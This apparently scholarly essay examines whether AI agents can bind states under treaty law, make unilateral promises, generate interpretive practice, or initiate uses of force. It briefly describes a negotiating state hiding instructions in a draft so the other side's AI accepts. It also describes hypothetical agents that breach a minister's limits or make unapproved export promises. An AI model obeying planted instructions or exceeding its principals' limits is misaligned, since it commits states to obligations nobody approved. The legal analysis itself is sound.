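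The second reading starts from Article 6, under which the capacity to make treaties belongs to the state. On this reading, the machine is merely an instrument through which the state exercises that capacity, like a telegraph, and Articles 7 and 8 regulate only people who present themselves as representatives. The drafting history gives this reading some support. The Commission's final draft provided that a person represents a state "only if" one of the listed conditions holds, except for those who represent it by office, whereas the Convention has just "if". The deletion doesn't prove that the diplomats wanted to allow other ways of representing a state, but the text they adopted doesn't expressly rule them out.

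Hutchinson's theory also supports the second reading more than he may have intended. He points out that states, treaties and the acts that make treaties are all creations of law. Even if individual humans could conclude treaties, the law would need a rule to connect a person's physical movements to their legal acts. If that connection is always artificial, states could agree to a rule that connects a machine's output to a legal act.

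Sir Humphrey Waldock, who prepared the drafts for the Commission, proposed that if full powers were late in arriving, a telegram reporting that the authority had issued them could stand in for the time being. That telegram reported a decision an official had already made. An AI agent that sends an acceptance after a minister has approved the text serves the same function as the telegraph. If the agent also settles the tariff rates, it is deciding terms of the treaty, which no telegraph did, and calling it an instrument assumes the point in dispute.

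A similar argument has arisen in road traffic law. Road traffic treaties require every moving vehicle to have a driver, and *New Technologies and Old Treaties* reports at least three interpretations of what that means for automated cars. Under the first, only a human who can steer, brake and accelerate the vehicle is a driver, so some automated vehicles would have none. States eventually amended one of these treaties, the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, evidently because they didn't want to rely on a broad reading of "driver". The amendment, which took effect in 2022, treats the requirement as met while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with the relevant rules.

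The first reading better explains "person" in Articles 2 and 7, while the second better explains "any other means" in Article 11. The two are partly compatible, since an AI system can't be a state's representative under the present text but can be part of an agreed method by which the state consents. Their supporters would still disagree about how much a state may leave to that method.

### What contract law offers

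Commercial law already has rules for contracts made by automated systems. UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law, prepared a 2005 convention on electronic communications in international contracts. Under Article 12, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no natural person reviewed the system's actions or the resulting contract. This applies whether the system deals with a human or with other software. Under UNCITRAL's 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding to whom a system's action is attributed. Otherwise, it is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. A party can't rely on a system's action if that party knew or should have known that the other side could not reasonably have expected the action.

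These contract rules look like an existing version of the instrument reading. A company, like a state, can't physically sign a contract. The law attributes the software's acts to the company that deployed it, and nobody thinks the software is a party to the contract. Applying the same rules to a state seems a small step.

The UNCITRAL texts remove one objection but do not supply the authority to contract, so a deal may still fail because the company lacked the power to make it or the law forbade it. For treaties, authority comes from Article 7, which uses the word "person". States wrote the commercial rules deliberately and have written nothing similar for treaties. An advocate could argue that the commercial rules reflect a general principle of law, a source that the International Court of Justice may apply. But many states have never joined the 2005 convention, and a principle about selling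 goods does not automatically extend to giving up sovereign rights.

A supplier whose software agrees to an absurd price can usually challenge the contract in a national court, but a government whose software accepts an absurd treaty may have no court to go to. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction.

Critics of the analogy also point out that some treaties can commit a whole population for decades. Other treaties arrange the mutual recognition of driving licences, while a government's commercial contract for submarines can run to tens of billions of dollars. High stakes are a good reason to keep people in charge of important treaties, but they don't show that the law already draws its line between treaties and contracts.

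### Four cases

Suppose first that an AI system negotiates a water-sharing agreement and the foreign minister signs it. This kind of drafting is feasible. *Large Language Models and International Law* tested language models on texts ranging from an extradition treaty between the United States and China to a ban on AI in nuclear command and control. The agreement binds the state on either reading, because the foreign minister has authority by office and Article 7(1) doesn't cover negotiating. Waldock's first draft would have required most negotiators below the rank of foreign minister to show credentials, but that rule was later dropped.

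If the system had invented a figure for the river's flow, the state might invoke Article 48, which covers errors about a fact that was an essential basis of the state's consent. But a state cannot invoke the error if it contributed to it by its own conduct or had reason to suspect it. A government that relied on its own software and checked nothing would therefore have difficulty using Article 48. If the other side had planted the false figure, Article 49 on fraud would be the better argument.

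In the second case, a government issues full powers that name an AI system, and the system signs electronically. On the human-only reading, the document isn't full powers because it doesn't designate a person, and the signature has no effect. The government could still consent to the treaty by confirming it. Article 8 covers only unauthorised acts "performed by a person", so its wording doesn't apply if the system is not a person. This makes little practical difference, because a letter from the foreign minister accepting the text would itself be an act of consent, provided that the other side agreed to that form.

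On the instrument reading, the result depends on whether the other state agreed to the method. A state cannot appoint an instrument as its representative, but the document does show that the government wanted the system's signature to count. If the other state knew this and went along with it, the two have arguably agreed on "other means" of expressing consent under Article 11, and the treaty binds. If the other state never agreed, there is no such method to rely on. A cautious counterpart would ask for a minister's signature, which takes little effort and removes the doubt.

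The third case is the strongest support for the second reading. Two states adopt a treaty providing that a message from a designated system counts as acceptance. That clause applies before the states have accepted the treaty that contains it because, under Article 24(4), provisions on how states establish their consent apply from the moment the states adopt the text.

If people have fixed the terms and the system only reports that a condition has been met, for example, that both parliaments have voted, even a strict human-only reader could accept the result, because people chose the terms and the trigger. If the system also settles the terms, the state is bound under the instrument reading, because it agreed to the method. A human-only reader could instead insist that every new treaty needs a human representative, in which case the system's message has no legal effect. Or she could treat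 the output as something the states owe under the first treaty, to which people did consent.

The second option has precedents. Under the 1974 convention on safety at sea, many technical amendments take effect unless enough states object in time, so a state can acquire new duties without any official accepting them on its behalf. But government delegates adopt those amendments, and states have time to review them before they take effect. A clause letting two AI agents set any tariff at any level overnight would delegate much more power. The Vienna Convention sets no express limit on how much a state may agree to in advance. Someone who reads it as allowing only humans to give consent would have to derive a limit from the concept of consent itself, which no court has done.

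In the fourth case, a government has told its system never to accept a tariff below 5%, but the system sends an acceptance at 3%. On the human-only reading, the message was never consent, unless it triggered a procedure that people had agreed beforehand. On the instrument reading, the closest rule is Article 47, under which a state can't invoke its representative's breach of instructions unless it had notified the other side of the limit beforehand. It would be strange to treat a state more leniently for trusting software than for trusting a diplomat, so on this reading the state is bound at 3% unless it had given advance notice of the 5% floor, in which case it can challenge the acceptance.

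A drawback of the human-only reading is that it would let a government send a machine to negotiate, confirm the bargains it likes, and disown the rest. The other state, which relied on the machine's message in good faith, would bear the loss. *Qatar v Bahrain* suggests that judges would be unlikely to accept this. Article 45 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties already prevents a state from challenging its consent on most grounds if it knew the facts and then acted as though the treaty were valid.

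Tampering is a different case because the message may not come from the state at all. If an intruder seizes the system and sends an acceptance, the best comparison is a forged signature. The Convention has no article on forgery and probably does not need one, because under both readings a state that has done nothing has not consented.

Manipulation that leaves the system running is a harder case. Suppose another negotiating state hides instructions in its draft, invisible to a human reader, that cause the system to accept. Article 49 fits well, because that state has induced the consent by fraud. Article 50 fits less well, because it is hard to describe this as the "corruption" of a representative. If a criminal gang or a state outside the negotiations planted the instructions, neither article applies, since both require the wrongdoer to be a negotiating state. Article 51 has no such limit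 and would protect a state whose human diplomat was threatened by a gang into signing, but it concerns coercion by acts or threats against a representative, and software cannot be threatened. A state whose system was deceived would have to rely on error, which gives weaker protection because the other side could reply that the state should have secured its own system.

The labels matter because consent obtained by coercing a representative has no legal effect from the start, while fraud only entitles the deceived state to challenge its consent. To do so, that state must notify the other parties in writing and, except in cases of special urgency, give them at least three months to object.

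Article 46 could be relevant whenever no human signs. Many constitutions reserve treaty-making to a president or a parliament, and an acceptance by software might breach them. The breach could invalidate the state's consent only if it was "manifest", which means objectively evident to a state acting in good faith and according to normal practice. If the acceptance bore no minister's name, the state receiving it might find it hard to claim that it noticed nothing unusual.

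### Would legal personality change anything?

One way round the word "person" might be to make the AI system a legal person, as states and companies are. International law has admitted new persons before. In 1949 the International Court of Justice advised that the United Nations was a legal person, although it was not a state, and reasoned that the subjects of a legal system need not all be alike. States could in principle do the same for software, but no treaty has done so.

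Legal personality alone would not allow an AI system to consent for a state, because being a legal person is different from having authority to represent a state. A company is a legal person but doesn't represent a state, and an ambassador can represent a state without being a party to its treaties. Article 7 would still have to be interpreted so that "person" includes artificial persons, and under that interpretation a government could also give full powers to a law firm. If an AI system had international personality, its agreements might fall outside the Convention, which applies only to treaties between states. The system, rather than its government, would be the party to any agreement it made in its own name.

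### Albania's virtual minister

Albania has come closest to testing whether software can hold a public office. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as a minister who would clean up public procurement. Diella's speech to parliament, delivered by a generated woman on a screen, included the claim that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*, 2025).

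However, the president's decree appointing Rama gave him "the responsibility for the creation and functioning of the Virtual Minister", as translated in the Manila Bulletin's *Albania’s leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025). A few days later, the president approved a 16-member cabinet that did not include Diella, according to the German broadcaster DW.

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of both decrees. The Court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026. It called the question new in its notice, which Epoka e Re published in full in *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026). The judges wrote that a technological tool cannot create, widen, transfer or replace public powers, but found that they could not review the decrees on any of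 the three grounds they considered. The wording affected only the prime minister and laid down no general rule, the members of parliament had no standing to bring a dispute between branches of government, and there was no office-holder whose appointment the Court could examine. The decrees stayed in force, as the Albanian Daily News reported in *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026).

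The Court published its full reasons on 9 November. It described the virtual minister as an AI program used as a tool for processing procurement data. Because the program was neither a natural person with legal capacity nor a minister in the legal sense, the Court reasoned, the constitutional rules on who may become a minister did not apply to it. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck down the provisions as unconstitutional, according to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

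The government has kept using the title. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reported that Rama called Diella an AI "instrument" at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. In November, after the ruling, Diella still appeared as "virtual minister" in a video about a new procurement model, according to 24 Orë's *“Më pak burokraci”- Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve*.

The case is a weak precedent for treaties. The Court was a national court ruling on national law, it was not asked about treaties, and it described what Diella is while explaining why it could not review the decrees. Even a genuine minister for procurement would not be on the list in Article 7(2), so Diella would have needed full powers to sign any treaty for Albania. Still, the only constitutional court known to have considered an AI "minister" decided that it was a tool for which the prime minister is responsible, not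 a minister.

That description fits the instrument reading fairly well. Rama is a head of government, and Article 7(2) lets him perform every act in making a treaty without showing a document that authorizes him. If Diella sent another state an acceptance on his instructions, and that state had agreed to receive it in that form, Albania could hardly escape the treaty by pointing out that Diella is not a minister, because the acceptance would be Rama's.

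## Acts that change a state's obligations after a treaty is made

After accepting a treaty, a state can still change its obligations. It can leave the treaty or suspend it, accept an amendment by staying silent, or make a binding promise outside any treaty. It can also apply the treaty in a way that gradually settles what the words mean. Some of these acts require a signed document and others do not, so a rule that stops AI systems from signing treaties may not stop them from changing the state's obligations in other ways.

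### Leaving or suspending a treaty

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can leave a treaty only as the treaty or the Convention allows. Many treaties contain a withdrawal clause. If a treaty has none, a party can leave with the consent of all the others. Otherwise, it must show that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies it, and then give at least twelve months' notice. A state may also try to end or suspend a treaty because another party has seriously breached it or circumstances have fundamentally changed. In those cases, Article 65 requires it to notify the other parties of what it proposes to do and why. If one of them objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement.

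Under Article 67(2), the last step is for the state to send the other parties a formal document. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can sign it without further proof of authority. If none of them has signed it, the other parties may ask "the representative of the State communicating it" to produce full powers.

The rule for withdrawing from a treaty is looser than the rule for joining one. Suppose a foreign ministry's AI system sends a notice withdrawing from a fisheries treaty, with no minister's name on it. A recipient that doubts the notice can demand full powers, which the system could not easily produce because that document names "a person or persons". But if no recipient asks, nothing in Article 67 expressly makes the notice void. Article 8 does not make it void either, because it deprives unauthorised acts of effect only if they relate to "the conclusion of a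 treaty".

Someone who thinks only humans can represent a state would reply that "representative" already means a person, that Article 67 merely saves recipients from having to check, and that the notice has to come from the state in any case. That is a good answer if nobody in the government wanted to withdraw. It is less convincing when the minister had told the system to withdraw if the fish stock fell below a certain level, because she then chose both the act and the condition for it.

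A mistaken withdrawal is usually easier to correct than a mistaken acceptance. Under Article 68, a state can revoke its notice until it takes effect, so a twelve-month notice period gives officials twelve months to discover and revoke a notice that their software sent by mistake. The rule gives little protection if the treaty allows immediate withdrawal. If the state stops performing the treaty in reliance on an invalid notice, it may commit a material breach, which could entitle the other parties to suspend or terminate the treaty.

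Machines also make it harder to determine what a state knows. Under Article 45, a state can lose the right to invoke another party's breach if it becomes aware of the facts and then behaves as though the treaty were still in operation. If a monitoring system records a breach in March but no official opens the report until November, no rule in the Convention determines whether the state became aware in March. A government that installed the system to detect breaches would struggle to plead ignorance, but a court might hesitate to treat an unread report as knowledge.

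### When silence binds

The 1974 convention on safety at sea, known as SOLAS, keeps its technical rules up to date by treating silence as acceptance. For most parts of its annex, an amendment that governments have adopted counts as accepted after a set period of at least a year, unless more than a third of the parties object by then or the objectors have at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. A government can stay out of a successful amendment by objecting in time, but it is bound if it does nothing.

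Treaties can work this way because Article 39 of the Vienna Convention lets them set their own rules for amendments. Without a special rule, an amendment to a treaty with many parties doesn't bind a party that hasn't agreed to it. The Convention itself gives effect to silence when a state makes a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes a provision as it applies to that state. Other states normally count as having accepted the reservation if they don't object within twelve months of being notified. However, a treaty can impose an obligation on a state outside it only if that state expressly accepts the obligation in writing.

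Suppose a proposed amendment would require new fire detectors on ferries, and a transport ministry uses an AI system to read its incoming notices. If the system breaks down and nobody sees the proposal, nobody has decided anything. If the system forwards the proposal and the minister chooses not to object, she has decided to accept it. She might instead have told the system to object to any amendment that would cost ferry operators more than 5 million euros. If the system estimates the cost at 4 million and therefore sends no objection, it has made a decision, at least about the cost, within a limit that a person chose.

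The state is bound in all these cases, as it would be if a clerk had lost the letter. The rule depends on whether an objection arrived by the deadline, so a requirement that a "person" represent the state does not apply.

Defenders of human-only decisions can correctly reply that people did decide, both when they ratified SOLAS and when their delegates adopted the amendment. But ratification was a decision about a procedure, made perhaps decades before anyone thought of the new detectors. Anyone who accepts ratification as enough human involvement needs a reason to reject other kinds of advance authorisation. The best reason is probably that human delegates also adopted the amendment.

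Unlike silence, an objection is a statement that has to come from the state, and the other parties might question one that only a machine had sent. A system could therefore bind its government to an amendment by failing to object, while an objection it did send might not prevent the government from being bound. A ministry could avoid the problem by having an official sign the objections, but it would also need somebody to check the amendments that the system recommends accepting.

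### Promises that need no treaty

A state can also bind itself by making a promise, even if no other state accepts it. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. While the cases were pending, French leaders announced that the tests would end, in a communiqué from the president's office, a diplomatic note, a presidential letter, a press conference, a speech to the UN General Assembly and a statement by the defence minister. In December 1974 the Court held that these statements together bound France, and that there was therefore no dispute left to decide.

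The promise can be oral. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, told a Danish diplomat that Norway would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to the whole of Greenland. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled that his statement bound Norway. Lawyers still argue about whether it was a one-sided promise or part of a bargain.

The International Law Commission (2006) drew on these cases in ten Guiding Principles. A declaration binds a state only if it shows a will to be bound, is clear and specific, and comes from "an authority vested with the power to do so". Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have that power because of their office. Any doubt about the scope of a declaration requires a narrow reading. The state cannot revoke the declaration arbitrarily, and whether a revocation is arbitrary depends partly on how far others have relied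 on the declaration.

A promise may still bind a state even if making it broke national law. In 1952 Colombia's foreign minister sent a note about Venezuela's sovereignty over the Los Monjes islands. The note was later annulled under Colombian law because the minister had no authority to make such a commitment, but the International Law Commission records that Colombia has not challenged it internationally.

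In 2006 the International Court of Justice considered whether other ministers can bind a state, in a case that the Democratic Republic of the Congo brought against Rwanda. Congo relied on a statement by Rwanda's justice minister that her government would shortly withdraw its remaining reservations to human rights treaties. Rwanda argued that a justice minister could not bind the state. The Court disagreed in principle. It said that states increasingly authorise other people to bind them on matters within those people's fields, including ministers with technical portfolios "and even certain officials". But the Court found the statement too vague to be a commitment, because the minister had not said which reservations Rwanda would withdraw or exactly when.

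### A promise from a government's AI agent

Suppose a trade ministry runs an AI agent that answers questions from other governments. A foreign ministry asks about gallium, a metal used in computer chips. The agent sends a reply that no official has seen, saying there will be no restrictions on gallium exports to that country before 2029.

The promise names the product, the beneficiary and the date, so it is specific enough, and more specific than the statement by Rwanda's justice minister. But specificity is weaker evidence of commitment when it comes from a language model. A minister who names a date has usually cleared it with colleagues, so precise words suggest that the government means to be bound. A language model can name a date that nobody has approved. A court that treated the agent's wording like a minister's could therefore infer an intention that nobody in the government had.

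Authority is the larger obstacle. The agent holds no office, and the Guiding Principles refer to other "persons" whom a state may authorise. If "persons" means human beings, the agent cannot be one. If the agent is only an instrument, its message is the ministry's own statement, and the question is whether the ministry can make promises about exports. After the Rwanda case, it might well be able to if the government has authorised it to make commitments in that field. The government would also need to have set up the agent to make commitments. The case for a binding promise is weaker if the government introduced the agent as an information service than if it told other states to negotiate with it. A notice on every message that the agent cannot commit the government would count heavily against a binding promise.

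Later events may matter more than the message. The International Law Commission takes account of the circumstances and other states' reactions, and it accepts that a state can bind itself by informal conduct, including silence on which others reasonably rely. If the ministry corrects the message the next day, the other government has lost little. But if officials learn of the promise and say nothing while the other country builds a chip factory that depends on the gallium, they have arguably adopted the promise. The state's obligation would then rest on its officials' conduct, so there would be no need to decide whether an AI agent can make promises.

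The Court treated the French statements as a whole, although some might not have bound France on their own. An AI agent could send hundreds of similar assurances in a week, and a foreign government might argue that together they amount to a commitment. But the French statements came from the president and from ministers acting under his authority, and an unauthorised agent does not gain that authority by repeating an assurance.

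### When machine conduct counts as practice

A state's conduct can also affect what a treaty means. Suppose a treaty abolishes duties on "agricultural machinery", and for three years both parties' customs software has let crop-spraying drones in duty-free. One government then wants to charge duty on the drones. The other replies that their shared practice has established that the treaty covers them.

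Article 31(3)(b) of the Vienna Convention supports this kind of argument if the practice "establishes the agreement of the parties" on interpretation. The UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019) sets out the International Law Commission's conclusions on applying the rule. Under these, practice can be any conduct of a party in carrying out its executive, legislative, judicial or other functions, which would seem to include clearing goods through customs. In an earlier draft (2013), the Commission's test was whether the conduct was "attributable to a party", and the actions of software that a customs service runs in its ordinary work would probably meet it.

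Agreement is harder to show. The parties must have taken a position on what the treaty means, and must share an understanding that they "are aware of and accept". If neither government knew how its software classified drones, the matching results show only that two programs, perhaps from the same supplier, reached the same answer. If one government published its classifications and the other's officials read them without protest, their silence might count as acceptance, provided the circumstances called for a reaction. This test therefore requires more awareness than is required of a minister who signs a treaty she hasn't read.

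Machine records that fall short of this can still be useful. In a dispute between Botswana and Namibia over Kasikili/Sedudu Island, the International Court of Justice considered a technical expert's report that one side had commissioned and kept internal. According to the International Law Commission, the report did not establish an agreement, but the Court held that it could support conclusions reached by other means. Unpublished customs logs might serve as similar limited support. An honest mistake in applying a treaty can also count as practice, but a manifest misapplication cannot.

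Under the International Law Commission's *Identification of customary international law* (2018), a customary rule also needs a general practice that is "accepted as law", which lawyers call *opinio juris*. Machines can supply a great deal of practice, but the amount does not show why they behave as they do. If a navy's unmanned boats always stay 500 metres from undersea cables, the navy may believe that the law requires it, or its engineers may want to avoid accidents. An order to the fleet stating that the distance is a legal duty would be much better evidence of *opinio juris* than records of a million voyages, and people would normally have approved that order.

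### Agents built to follow treaties

In *Treaty-Following AI*, Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi propose that states build agents that obey their government except where an action would breach a chosen treaty. The proposal extends the broader idea of law-following AI, which O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) also discuss in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. Maas and Olasunkanmi worry that a loyal but lawless agent might break a treaty to help its government, even if nobody ordered it to. Other states could not tell whether the breach was deliberate and might assume it was, so even an honest government would find it harder to make credible promises.

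In the simplest design, the agent checks its goal and plan before it acts. It looks for treaty provisions that the plan might breach and considers the plausible readings of each. If the text is unclear, it may consult other rules of international law or the rulings of a designated tribunal. It then estimates how likely a breach is and refuses to act if the risk is higher than the treaty allows.

Maas and Olasunkanmi considered the agents of 2025 too brittle for direct use, though they expected more capable ones before long. In experiments by Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, language models correctly described how to identify customary law, but then relied on sources such as reports from non-profit groups instead of evidence of what states do and accept as law. Better legal reasoning would not remove every difficulty Maas and Olasunkanmi describe. A model's written reasoning may not reflect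 how it reached its answer, and a hostile state could fill the internet with false evidence of how governments apply a treaty. *Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that the proposal has a technical gap because it assumes an AI can "reflect" on legal issues and decide to refuse an illegal action. Whether the agent reliably refuses may matter most to the other parties, though, and they could test that without settling whether it reflects.

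An agent can follow a treaty without deciding what the treaty means. Suppose a treaty limits each party's catch to 10,000 tonnes of fish. An agent that stops the fleet at 10,000 tonnes is applying the treaty. If it also has to work out whether squid count as fish, it is interpreting the treaty, but only to guide its own behaviour. Maas and Olasunkanmi call this an internal compliance mechanism. The agent's reading does not bind anyone else. If the agent wrongly leaves out squid, its state may have exceeded the quota, and a tribunal would not have to defer to the agent's reading.

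That would change if the parties adopted an option in *Treaty-Following AI* and provided that the "subsequent practice" used to interpret their treaty also includes, or primarily means, the practice of their AI agents. This would help the agents settle on the same reading and make it harder for outsiders to mislead them with false evidence. But if the agents on both sides then treated squid as outside the quota thousands of times, they could change what each state owes the other without any official having considered the question. States are free to agree on special rules of interpretation, so people would have consented to the method, but not to the result. The same difficulty arises when two machines settle a treaty's terms.

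As a safeguard, Maas and Olasunkanmi also suggest giving a human tribunal the final say on what the treaty means. It could rule on disputes and on hypothetical cases, and the agents would follow its rulings. The tribunal could answer the squid question once, and the agents would then count the catch. Its rulings might depart over time from what the parties wanted, as can happen with any international court, and a government that disliked them enough might leave the treaty.

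## Whether an attack begun by a machine is a use of force by the state

Treaty law lists the people who can act for a state, but the law on the resort to force doesn't specify whether a president, a parliament or a general must make the decision, so each country's constitution settles the matter. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, while in Germany the Bundestag must normally approve armed operations abroad. An American president who orders a strike without asking Congress may violate the Constitution, but that doesn't make the strike illegal under the UN Charter, just as a unanimous vote in parliament doesn't make an invasion legal.

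If international law forbids a state to let software start a war, the rule must come from something other than a list of authorised decision-makers. It might come from the legal definitions of force and armed attack, if these include a human element such as intention.

### Force and armed attack

The Charter doesn't define the "force" that Article 2(4) forbids. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, explains that it means armed force, judged by its effects, whatever the weapon. A missile from an AI-controlled drone counts if it harms people or property, and so does software that makes aircraft crash by attacking air traffic control. A growing number of states would include cyber operations that cause comparable damage to computer systems or data. Buchan excludes purely economic harm, such as a stock market crash, and incidents that are too minor,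 although some states and scholars disagree. In his view, sending an armed drone across a border is not a use of force if it doesn't fire, though it may be an unlawful threat.

An armed attack, which gives the victim a right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, is more serious than other uses of force. The International Court of Justice drew this distinction in *Nicaragua v United States* (1986). The United States had armed rebels in Nicaragua and mined its harbours, and claimed to be defending El Salvador and other neighbours against Nicaraguan attacks. The Court held that only "the most grave forms" of force are armed attacks, and that their "scale and effects" distinguish them from a mere frontier incident. Sending armed bands into another country can be an armed attack, but giving weapons to rebels there is not.

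A state can therefore suffer illegal force without gaining a right to respond with force. The United States disagrees and treats any unlawful use of force as an armed attack. In *On Iranian Gunboats*, Craig Martin calls this a minority position.

Neither Article 2(4) nor Article 51 mentions intention. Lawyers have seldom needed to ask whether the articles implicitly require it, because a state that fires a missile has usually intended to do so.

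### Johnston's case that the decision-maker is irrelevant

Katie Johnston, a law lecturer at the University of Liverpool, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the "Armed Attack" Threshold in International Law* that even fully autonomous AI changes little. Her article and Buchan's both appeared in International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026).

Johnston regards AI as a means of deciding to use force, or of supplying the reasons for a decision that people make. Humanitarian law is concerned with how and why attackers decide as they do, but she argues that the law on the resort to force is not. The definition of an armed attack contains no subjective element, such as fault or intention, so the threshold is the same whether a human or a machine began the attack, and whether or not either was mistaken. The use of AI also does not by itself make an attack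 more or less grave, because a missile that destroys a barracks does the same damage whoever or whatever launched it.

Johnston thinks lawyers will still have to consider what it means for an attack to be "imminent", as with any new weapon. This matters to states that claim a right to strike before they are attacked. Many other consequences will depend on general rules, especially those on attribution. She thinks the law on the resort to force should not change its own standards in anticipation of how those rules may develop.

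The text of the Charter supports her, and so does a passage in the International Court of Justice's 2003 judgment in *Oil Platforms*, where the Court called the requirement that self-defence be necessary "strict and objective". But other passages in the Court's judgments are harder to reconcile with her view. In the *Nicaragua* case, the Court found it difficult to classify certain raids into Honduras and Costa Rica, partly because it knew little about their "possible motivations". In *Oil Platforms*, the United States relied on a missile strike on an American-flagged tanker in Kuwaiti waters. The Court observed that a missile fired from more than 100 km away could not have been aimed at that ship, only programmed to hit some target in the area. It also found no proof that a mine had been laid with "the specific intention of harming" American vessels.

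Those remarks probably do not establish that a strike by a weapon that chooses its own target could hardly ever count as an armed attack, although read literally they would mean that. Iran was at war with Iraq at the time, and the Court was deciding whether anyone had attacked the United States in particular. It was not considering an attack that nobody intended.

Leys (2020), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, takes the opposite view to Johnston on one point. He suggests that a state may have no right of self-defence when another state's autonomous weapons attack it without a human commander's close involvement. He relies on the distinction in *Nicaragua* between sending fighters, which can be an armed attack, and supplying weapons, which can't. If an autonomous weapon is a weapon and not a fighter, sending one may not be an armed attack.

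This is a strained reading of the case. The Court was discussing weapons supplied to someone else, who then decides whether to fight, but a state whose own missile battery fires has not supplied weapons to anyone. Leys also relies on the Court's treatment of naval mines, which explode without anyone choosing the ship. Yet in *Oil Platforms* the Court expressly left open the possibility that mining a single warship could justify self-defence. Leys acknowledges that scepticism about his suggestion may be justified, and that a court could look at the level of damage instead.

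### Whether Article 2(4) requires intention

Buchan also asks whether a state must be at fault to breach the prohibition itself. Under some rules of international law, a state is responsible only if it was at fault, for example because it acted intentionally or negligently (subjective responsibility). Under others, fault is irrelevant (objective responsibility). According to the International Law Commission, which kind applies depends on the individual rule. Most scholars who write about Article 2(4) think that it requires intention, but they can mean several things by this, and the differences matter when a machine makes a mistake.

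| What the rule requires | State A aims at one building in State B and hits another | State A aims at State B and hits State C | A fault launches a missile that nobody meant to launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to hit that specific target | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| Hostile intent towards the state that was hit | Breach | No breach | No breach |
| General intent to use force | Breach | Breach | No breach |
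| No intent, only causation (Buchan's view) | Breach, if foreseeable | Breach, if foreseeable | Breach, if foreseeable |

Most scholars who have looked closely at the question favour requiring hostile intent. One of their arguments is that the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, a forerunner of Article 2(4), renounced war "as an instrument of national policy", and a state can hardly pursue a policy by accident. Buchan answers that Article 2(4) is much broader than the Pact because it covers force in general, not just war.

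Those who think a use of force requires intention also argue from two related prohibitions. Unlawful intervention in another state's affairs involves coercion, and both coercion and a threat of force seem to require intention. They conclude that a use of force, being closely related to both, requires it too. Buchan replies that these are separate prohibitions with separate content, and that a state can commit violence without coercing anyone. He seems right, because a threat is a message and is hard to send unintentionally, while a bomb can do damage without anyone intending it.

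The most important argument concerns the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia. The pilots were using an outdated map. China protested strongly but did not expressly accuse the United States of breaching the ban on force. Supporters of the intention requirement infer from this that China saw no breach because the United States had no hostile intent towards it. Buchan points out that China called the bombing a violation of international law "whether deliberate or not", and that Russia and Iraq said it violated the UN Charter. He reads these statements as support for objective responsibility, although he admits they could also fit a rule against negligent force. The episode is weak evidence for either side, because none of the three states named Article 2(4) and all had political reasons to condemn NATO.

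Buchan's better evidence is the statements governments have recently published on cyber operations, which easily spread beyond their targets. He finds that none of these statements makes intention or negligence a condition of breaching Article 2(4). Australia and New Zealand consider effects that were "intended or reasonably expected", so an expected effect can count even if nobody intended it. The United States listed intent in 2012, but only as one factor among several. A government may leave intention out of a policy paper without rejecting it, but these statements are the closest thing to an official position on machines that do more damage than their operators wanted.

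Buchan also argues on practical grounds that an intention requirement would create a loophole. A state could escape responsibility if its air defence shot down the wrong country's aircraft, or if software meant to protect its own networks malfunctioned and attacked someone else's. The victim would also have to prove what a foreign government had intended. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity who reached similar conclusions in March 2026, adds that when a machine-learning system causes the harm, the information needed to reconstruct an intention may not exist.

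### What a state must have caused

Buchan argues that even without a fault requirement, a state is not responsible for every accident involving its weapons, because it must have caused the harm. He tests this in two steps. The first, factual step is whether the harm would have happened but for what the state did. If a state sends a drone over its neighbour and the drone crashes into a village, this test is easily met, because there would have been no crash without the flight.

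The second step is a legal test that excludes consequences that are too remote. Norway has asked whether the harm was a direct result, and the United States has asked whether it was a proximate one. Buchan thinks that a directness test excludes too many knock-on effects and that "proximate" is too vague. He prefers to ask whether a reasonable state in the same position would have foreseen the forcible effects occurring in the ordinary course of events.

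When a surveillance drone crashes in a storm, its owner is responsible if the storm was forecast, but not if the weather was freakishly bad. If a hacker takes over a military system, the state is responsible if it should have expected such an attack. If the state hasn't trained and tested a system well enough to predict its behaviour, Buchan considers almost any resulting harm foreseeable. He would apply the same approach to software that is sent to copy data but learns to destroy it. A state that can't be reasonably confident about what its system will do should not deploy it, and should be held responsible for the results if it does.

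Buchan distinguishes this from negligence, because a state can be responsible for foreseeable harm even after taking every reasonable precaution. For example, if a state plants a virus in a sealed-off nuclear facility and a technician accidentally releases it onto the internet, the state that made the virus is responsible for the damage elsewhere, however carefully it tried to contain the virus. In his hacking examples, though, the answer depends on how well the state tested and secured the system, and a negligence inquiry would examine much the same evidence. On his account, how well a government prepared is irrelevant to fault, but it can still determine whether the government caused a use of force.

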